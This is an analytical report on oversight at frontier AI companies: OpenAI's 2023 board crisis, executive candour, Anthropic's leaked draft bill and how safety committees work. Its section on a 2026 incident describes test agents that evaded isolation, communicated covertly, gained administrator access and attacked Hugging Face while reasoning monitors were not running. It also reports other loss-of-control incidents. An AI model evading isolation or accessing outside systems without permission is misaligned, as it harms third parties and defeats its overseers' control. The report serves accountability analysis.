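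The directors might have kept more support if they had explained why they dismissed Altman. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance". Shear asked for the reasons when he took the job and wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to Imperial College London's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Neither statement gave the actual reason. Nadella testified that he never received "a specific answer", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, and he guessed that jealousy might have played a part. Employees had to choose between Altman and the board without knowing exactly what the board accused him of.

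The directors had Sutskever's long document but may have had reasons to withhold it, since publishing it could have exposed the executives who had complained and invited a lawsuit from Altman. They could still have prepared a short statement with a few examples they were free to disclose. They could also have asked those executives to sign it, although some might have refused.

The board's silence was part of a wider lack of preparation. The directors seem to have expected the company to carry on under Murati, but they had not made sure she would stand by the decision or found another chief executive in case she changed her mind. They had not secured Microsoft's support either. They also seem to have misjudged Brockman, who quit the day they removed him from the board.

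If the directors had told more people in advance, Altman might have found out and begun his campaign before the vote. According to Mowshowitz, Sutskever was afraid enough of Altman to send his evidence to the board as disappearing messages. Secrecy helped the directors win the vote but left them with few allies afterwards, while investors, a communications consultant and most of the senior managers worked for Altman's return.

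Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to pressure her to reinstate Altman, Fortune (2023) reported that December. She said the directors had dismissed him to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. But by the end of the weekend, many people inside the company believed the board was about to destroy it.

### The WilmerHale review

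Taylor and Summers made up the committee that oversaw the promised review, and in December 2023 they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Neither had taken part in the dismissal, which was an advantage, but both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. A finding that he should go would have reopened the crisis they had come to settle.

WilmerHale's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives. They reviewed the complaints that had reached the previous board and other issues they identified. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings.

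The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. In their view, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They found that the November 17 announcement had accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. The directors had believed that their actions would ease management problems and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company. They had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without telling important stakeholders in advance and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

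The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's new board took this as support for keeping him, but a board can reasonably dismiss or keep a chief executive it no longer trusts when his conduct doesn't oblige it to remove him. OpenAI also left out of the summary whether Altman had misled the directors, which was the central accusation.

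OpenAI never released a full report, though many employees and executives had expected one. It published only a summary, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). Altman has since recalled that new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputes this. Outsiders therefore cannot see which allegations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each.

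The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat, less than four months after the agreement that kept him off it. It also elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo remained.

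The new directors knew far more about running large organisations than the old independent directors, but Campbell testified that they had less experience of safety. D'Angelo and Seligman later joined the Safety and Security Committee, which could halt a release, so the change of directors also affected who held that power.

### Was the dismissal justified?

The former directors still defended their decision six months later, as BGR's *Ex-OpenAI board members have no regrets* (2024) reports. Toner has since told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board's job was to make sure the company did the right thing, and that it could not do that unless it could trust the chief executive and get the information it needed. On this view, the directors did their duty, and people with more practical power then overruled them.

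David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave this argument some legal support at the trial. He testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He also said a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion relied on facts they asked him to assume. But his general account of a board's duties is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that the directors had discretion to act.

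Others have criticized how the board handled the firing. MacLellan (2023) wrote during the crisis that directors are not supposed to be "massively bungling a CEO's firing" in public. Nadella called the attempt "amateur city". Someone can accept the directors' reasons and still make this criticism, which is supported by WilmerHale's findings about the missing inquiry and the lack of notice.

Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. Those who think the dismissal was a mistake can also point to OpenAI's later growth, which had made the nonprofit very rich and brought the company's value to $852 billion by May 2026. At the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft asked Schizer whether a lack of money had kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board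 had done its job. This exchange does not settle whether the directors could believe what Altman told them, and a company can grow very quickly under a chief executive who misleads his board.

The case for dismissing Altman looks stronger now than in 2023, when the public had only the board's one-sentence accusation. Four people who worked closely with him have since testified about serious problems with his honesty. All four had some part in the events leading to his removal, which gives them a reason to defend it, but two of them, Murati and Sutskever, also supported his return. The jury in Musk's lawsuit was not asked whether the board had been right to act.

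On this evidence, the directors had adequate grounds for dismissing Altman but handled the dismissal badly. It is less certain that they could have made it last. A fuller explanation might have kept Murati and Sutskever on their side, and perhaps some of the staff, but the share sale would still have been pending and Microsoft would still have been ready to hire everyone who left. The directors would probably have needed to reach an understanding with Microsoft and find a successor committed to staying before they voted, without Altman finding out about either.

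## How far does oversight depend on executives telling the truth?

A board can use its powers only on matters it knows about, and it learns of most of them from the executives it oversees. So when OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that Altman had not been candid with them, the complaint was serious, even if it can sound minor beside the dangers a frontier AI company is supposed to guard against.

Directors usually work part-time. They meet a few times a year, read papers that managers have prepared and question executives who helped to set the agenda. Suppose a board has the power to halt a model's release. If the chief executive wrongly assures the directors that the safety tests are complete, they will probably let the release go ahead. If he doesn't mention the release, they won't discuss it. In both cases the board still has its legal power but doesn't use it. Directors can check a false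 assurance by asking for the documents, but an omission is harder to catch because they have no reason to ask.

Company law largely accepts that boards depend on what executives tell them. Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible, since directors aren't expected to rerun technical work such as cybersecurity tests themselves, but it also gives them little legal reason to doubt a reassuring report.

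### The complaints against Altman

Former colleagues have accused Altman of several specific omissions and false statements. Many of the details come from interviews and two 2025 books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, rather than from sworn testimony.

The best-known complaint is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She was not under oath, and she must have meant the independent directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. Taylor and Summers replied in the *Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought to tell the independent directors, but it doesn't contradict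 Toner's account.

In the same interview, Toner said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. According to Hagey, a director found out from a conversation at a dinner party. OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had neither personally invested in the fund nor had a financial interest in it. In 2024 it transferred control of the fund to another partner. Nobody disputes that Altman was the legal owner. The disagreement is about whether he hid this from the directors or thought it unimportant.

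The complaint that matters most for safety is about approvals. Toner said in the same podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Hagey, Altman told directors in a late 2022 meeting that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that a director learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this to the *New York Times* in 2024 and then confirmed it.

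Hagey's account of the meeting is based on interviews. Taylor replied to Toner that the WilmerHale review had not traced the dismissal to concern about product safety. That does not address Toner's point, because directors can lose trust in someone who misinforms them about a safety approval without believing that the product is dangerous.

Toner also accused Altman of giving directors different accounts of what their colleagues thought. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she says he then lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, though McCauley had not said so. A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that Altman admitted handling the matter clumsily but denied trying to manipulate the board.

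Sutskever's deposition for Musk's lawsuit gives this complaint some sworn support. He confirmed that he had accused Altman of setting executives against one another, but acknowledged that much of his evidence had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people concerned.

Altman's outside investments raise a separate problem, because they could give him a personal reason to favour some of OpenAI's deals over others. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2024 that he held stakes in more than 400 companies, worth at least $2.8 billion, and that a growing number of them did business with OpenAI. *Wired* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which he had invested. These are journalists' findings, not testimony. Taylor told the *Journal* that Altman had followed OpenAI's policies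 and been open about his investments.

OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024. When it made a deal with Reddit two months later, its chief operating officer led the negotiations and the independent directors approved the terms, because Altman was a Reddit shareholder. Recusal works well for a single deal but is less useful when a chief executive sets the company's general direction. A decision to build far more data centres, for instance, could raise the value of energy companies such as Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has invested heavily. A board also can't ask an executive to step aside from a decision because of an interest it doesn't know about.

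Some of these episodes would be forgivable on their own, since a busy chief executive will sometimes forget to tell the board things. If Hagey's account is right, the false assurance about safety approvals would be the most serious, because it concerned what the directors were there to check. Murati's and Sutskever's testimony makes the general accusation more credible but doesn't prove each specific allegation.

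### What the trial settled

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to rule on Altman's honesty. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving OpenAI $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that hours of testimony centred on Altman's integrity, and that most observers expected the result to depend on whether jurors believed Musk or Altman.

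The outcome of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI depended on a filing deadline rather than on whether executives had told the truth. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

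The judge said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding that Musk sued too late. She was not commenting on whether Altman was honest. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* makes the same distinction in its title. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had run out of time was a question of fact.

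The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had lied. To rule on the merits, the jurors would have had to decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him. That would still have left most of the directors' complaints open, including the complaint that Altman had misinformed Toner about GPT-4.

The trial was a more useful source of evidence than WilmerHale's interviews, which stayed private. Musk's lawyers could make witnesses answer under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge their answers. This is an odd way to oversee a company, since the evidence became public only because a competitor's owner sued.

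### Anthropic's draft bill

Lawmakers and the public also depend on what companies tell them, and a company can take one position in public and a weaker one in private. Critics accused Anthropic of doing this in October 2026.

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Under the company's published framework, Congress should preempt, or override, state law only if the federal regime met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures.

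On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Stanciuc (2026) summarised its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first.

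The procedure would be slow and demanding. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, points out that the commerce secretary would have to sign off personally on a detailed case and show that nothing less restrictive would work. A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

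The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It listed halting a dangerous model as one of the powers states would lose, but Wiblin notes that a drafting gap left this clause unconnected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would have kept that power. He finds it hard to see why the clause was there unless Anthropic meant to remove the power.

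Hashim and others compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House of Representatives had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that self-certified evaluators would compete by offering companies the easiest audits. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. He also thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would. The draft would have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does directly.

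Anthropic first defended the draft by saying, through a spokesperson, that it represented the proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, disagreed. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that the bill was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state law. He said that the bill should not have overridden state law at all by Anthropic's own standard.

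Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a longer reply on October 18, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices because those offices wanted to see its ideas as legislation, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. The thresholds came from California law. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but he accepted that the standard for using that power could not be so high that officials never used it.

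The worry about abuse is plausible, since earlier in 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Wiblin partly sympathizes with this concern but argues that it doesn't justify weakening the states. He would let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that stopping a model would not depend on one federal official.

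Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption to "better match the intentions" of the June framework. This concedes part of Bores's point, because wording that already matched the framework would not need the change. Cimino also said that Anthropic would:

- make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model
- reconsider the risk thresholds
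- propose requirements for evaluators, and look for ways to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

He did not promise that states could halt a model themselves. By October 22 Anthropic had not produced a final version, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). It also reports criticism from the opposite direction by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who warned that the draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

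None of this shows that Anthropic lied to Congress. The offices that received the draft could read every clause, and companies routinely share proposals in private. But the public, and perhaps many of Anthropic's employees, knew only the June position. Wiblin complains that private circulation made it very hard for anyone inside or outside the company to object. Anthropic quickly promised changes after the leak, which suggests that he is right about the value of publicity.

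A letter to Congress raises more concern about candour. According to Calvin, Anthropic told lawmakers that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this explanation. Amodei replied to Calvin publicly, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises him as accepting that the company could have handled both the letter and the draft bill better. Wiblin says Amodei blamed the trouble with the bill on communication. That could explain the vague wording on preemption, but it hardly explains the 45-day limit.

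### What the law requires of executives

An executive's duty to be candid with the board comes from general company law. In Delaware, officers owe the company the same fiduciary duties as directors. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the state's Court of Chancery held that officers must also watch for warning signs in the area they run and report them upwards. An executive with a personal interest in a deal can protect it from challenge by disclosing the important facts and getting approval from directors who have no such interest.

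Directors must make some effort to stay informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal outbreak of listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no regular way to hear about food safety. Directors of a frontier AI company might face a similar claim if they received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities. The standard is lenient, however. Directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system, but they are not liable merely because an executive lied to them.

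These duties are also difficult to enforce from outside. Usually the company has to sue, or shareholders have to sue on its behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders in 2023, so enforcement was left to the board and the attorneys general. The board could dismiss the chief executive much more quickly than it could sue him.

Securities law protects investors. When someone is buying or selling shares, it forbids false or misleading statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

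Listed companies must also publish regular reports, which the chief executive certifies personally. Anthropic has had to meet these requirements since November. According to Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând*, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that each version of Claude "directly accelerates" the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Investors could sue if a claim like this proved false and important to them. These rules would give the public much less protection from a danger that didn't threaten the share price.

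California's SB 53 comes closest to a duty of candour about safety. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. As Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer that breaks these rules faces the same civil penalty as one that fails to comply with its own framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

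The ban took effect in January 2026, too late to cover anything OpenAI's directors complained about in 2023. It applies to the company, so an executive would not normally pay the fine. It is unclear whether the ban covers what an executive tells directors in private. A company also need not disclose a danger it has never discussed, unless another part of the law requires a report. Anthropic's draft bill might have overridden the ban.

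### Character or system?

Some people conclude from OpenAI's history that the character of a company's leaders is decisive. An honest chief executive can make a weak board effective by bringing it bad news early, while a dishonest one can get around most procedures. On this view, it makes sense to look at how leaders behave when honesty or caution is against their interests.

Amodei defends Anthropic partly by pointing to decisions that put it at a disadvantage. He told Calvin that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks, and that it probably lost much of its lead as a result. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Such decisions are better evidence than promises, but Amodei himself acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each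 of them. They are also weak evidence of how the same people would behave under greater pressure, or what their successors would do.

The opposing view is that a sound system has to work whoever is in charge. The best argument for it is that people judge character badly, even when they know someone well. Sutskever worked with Altman for years before he concluded that Altman should go, and then signed the letter asking for him back. Outsiders who have never met Altman or Amodei are unlikely to judge them better.

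The OpenAI complaints also show that a board can counter a chief executive who is not forthcoming if directors have other sources of information, as they did with Altman. Toner discovered the missing approvals because she asked for a written record. An employee told a director about the test in India. Murati supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's document. A board could make such access routine by receiving safety approvals directly from the people who sign them and by meeting safety staff without executives in the room. It could also employ a few people to read the underlying test results.

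Any system of oversight needs some honest people, because someone has to write the record truthfully, and the chief executive usually has a say in who is hired to write it. But a board can greatly reduce its dependence on any one person, which is why the second view is stronger. A board can test its dependence by counting how many people would have to mislead the directors, or keep quiet, for a serious danger to stay hidden from them. For some decisions at OpenAI in 2022, one person may have been enough to keep such a danger from the board.

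## Have boards used their safety powers since 2023?

At OpenAI, a board committee has asked the company to delay models at least twice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026 that he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

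Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, because he was under oath and lawyers could question him. It is also thin, because outsiders don't know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the SSC, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. The power to halt a release matters most when the chief executive badly wants to go ahead, and there is no public example of the SSC stopping a release against his wishes.

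The informal delays may have mattered more than the two formal ones. The committee can delay a launch just by asking for a missing test result, and no one records a veto. But it can only do this when it reviews a model, and the most serious incident at OpenAI so far began well before any release.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 of these agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over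 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The breach is a useful test of governance because people at OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. Not For Private Gain reconstructs their decisions from OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

The agents had been exchanging messages since May 12, the day Kolter testified. A team at OpenAI noticed that month that agents working on separate tasks were in contact, but did not understand how significant this was. Models in training had also found a way to reach the internet without permission. It is not known whether anyone told the SSC. A repeated failure to keep agents isolated probably should reach a board committee, even if a single oddity in a test might not normally do so.

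On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required". Whether to continue or stop was a safety decision, but there is again no public evidence that the SSC heard about the activity or the advice.

On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the agents' messages, and resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7. The decision to resume is harder to defend than the earlier ones because staff had by then linked the activity to the tests and seen it damage the company's own systems. They could have waited for someone senior to approve the restart. It is not known whether they told the SSC before resuming. A rule requiring staff to notify the committee after such an incident would have given it a chance to object.

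The agents attacked Hugging Face over the following weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI realised only then, about a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible, and it announced this on July 21. Nobody at OpenAI could have told the SSC about the attack while it was happening, because nobody there knew. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Better reporting to the board would not have fixed that, although directors could have asked which tests the monitors covered.

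The SSC's first publicly known role came after the disclosure, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain what the committee knew before the disclosure.

None of the decisions before the attack was about releasing a model. The restructuring agreements direct the SSC to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which includes testing, but it is unclear whether its right of approval also covers testing. The SSC could therefore have reviewed every release as carefully as Kolter described and still have missed the problems that led to the breach.

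OpenAI's main defence is that every major AI company has this problem. In a statement to CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI's case was more serious in several ways, including that its staff noticed the problem early and then failed to fix it. This bears directly on governance because there was a warning that someone could have passed on.

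### Criticism of the committee, and OpenAI's response

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the capacity for the job, because its members are part-time and it has no known staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive.

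When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This was a reasonable answer about research staff, but Not For Private Gain objects that it ignores the nonprofit's other job, overseeing the PBC. If Taylor thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, that may help explain why it has been slow to hire anyone to support the SSC.

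The campaign also worries about directors' business ties, and counted six of the ten directors in September as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the SSC in 2024, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, he also holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI in late 2025. David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers. OpenAI announced their appointments on July 21, the same day it disclosed its role in the breach.

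People who depend on a company's products, or own part of one of its suppliers, are not the ideal people to slow it down. These ties don't show that any director put business first, though, and a customer might even want OpenAI to be more careful.

OpenAI's clearest response to complaints about independence was to appoint Paul Christiano as its second nonprofit-only director on September 9. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also suggests that the timing had more to do with publicity than with governance, since the appointment came during an uproar over safety and six weeks before the deadline.

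Even if publicity was part of the motive, Christiano's appointment should make the SSC better at its work. He has the technical background to judge the evidence himself and knows what to ask for. He can't make up for a lack of staff, particularly as he is keeping his government post as an adviser.

His recusal from OpenAI matters appears to apply only to that government work, so he can take part fully in the SSC's decisions. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also recuse himself from all model evaluations, so the government won't have his help evaluating any company's models.

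OpenAI's managers have made other changes. Xinhua reports that the company set out to isolate its tests more thoroughly, restrict their internet access and add monitoring. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company.

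### Who decided to pause?

In September 2026, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step that a safety committee might be expected to demand. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, an essay published on November 30 and credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI presents the pause as the company's own decision, one that put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

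The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It is unclear whether executives decided this alone or the Safety and Security Committee asked for it. If the committee was behind the decision, it would be the most important known use of its powers. If executives acted alone, the decision would be evidence of their caution but wouldn't show whether the committee could have made them wait.

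OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level, given suitable tools, can find new vulnerabilities by itself and use them to attack many well-defended systems. Under the practices OpenAI announced in 2024, executives should have briefed the SSC on the safety evaluation before the launch. That was probably the committee's most consequential review so far, and it would be useful to know what the members asked for.

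### The annual report and the attorneys general

OpenAI could have answered some of these questions in the report on progress towards its mission that the restructuring agreements require the PBC to publish at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report about a year later. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

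Even a published report may contain little about oversight. Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University scholar, points out that a PBC's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms. Directors could therefore leave out their own failures of oversight. Not For Private Gain has asked, among other things, when OpenAI told the SSC about each incident, how the committee responded, how much money and staff it has, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

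The attorneys general can apply more pressure. Rob Bonta of California announced a formal investigation of the breach in September 2026. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not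 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

If the figure is right, it matters to the SSC as well as the public. Directors can reasonably leave one failed test to the staff, but a safety committee ought to know about a pattern of more than 80 losses of control. The attorney general may have seen the full list before the committee did.

Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Staff had seen warning signs by July 7. It is less clear that they could have foreseen an attack on another company, and OpenAI can argue that the signs are easier to interpret in hindsight.

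Bonta is asking for a fine of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by two defendants, but it could be much higher if the court counted violations by the number of people misled. The other remedies matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

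The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to restrain the PBC, but published accounts describe no claim for breach of the restructuring agreements. One possible reason is that such a claim would be hard to prove, because the agreements govern what directors may consider in safety decisions, and no director is known to have taken part in the decisions of May, June and July. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI only as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must put the mission first, which seems right on the available evidence.

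The suit could still reveal what the SSC knew, since the state may be able to obtain the committee's records and question directors under oath. Other officials are also asking for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena about the July intrusion, and the subpoena's definition of "OpenAI" includes the foundation and board members. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

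Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a particular reason to act because state law makes her the representative of Delaware nonprofits' beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). When she allowed the restructuring, she promised to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety". The agreements also provide for regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorneys general, but neither side has made public what they discuss. The attorneys general may have pressed OpenAI in private, but outsiders would find that as hard to see as the SSC's work.

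### Anthropic, Google and Meta

There is even less public information about the other companies' boards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is best known for choosing directors, such as the technology entrepreneur Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. These appointments show that the trust has used its power to choose directors, but not whether those directors have ever slowed a launch.

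In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three comparable incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Not For Private Gain attributes these to tests that an outside vendor had set up wrongly, which would make them less serious than OpenAI's breach. A board could still have asked who checked the vendor's work. It is unclear whether the trust or the board's safety and risk committee asked this.

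Anthropic chose to delay its Mythos-class models, but the delay is not evidence that the board used its powers. Directors may have insisted on the delay or simply approved it, or executives may have decided on it without them.

Google's most visible change in 2026 came in August, when it moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company that deals with governments and public policy. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the move led to fears that the team would lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats.

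Separating a review team from the people who build the models could help, since reviewers who report to the head of a division may hesitate to delay its products. But a team outside Google DeepMind may hear about new models later and have less chance to examine them. Global affairs also has to protect Google's reputation and its relations with governments, which could make it reluctant to record bad news. The move would worry critics less if the team kept full access to the models and could report directly to Alphabet's board. It is unclear whether the directors considered either condition or discussed the move at all.

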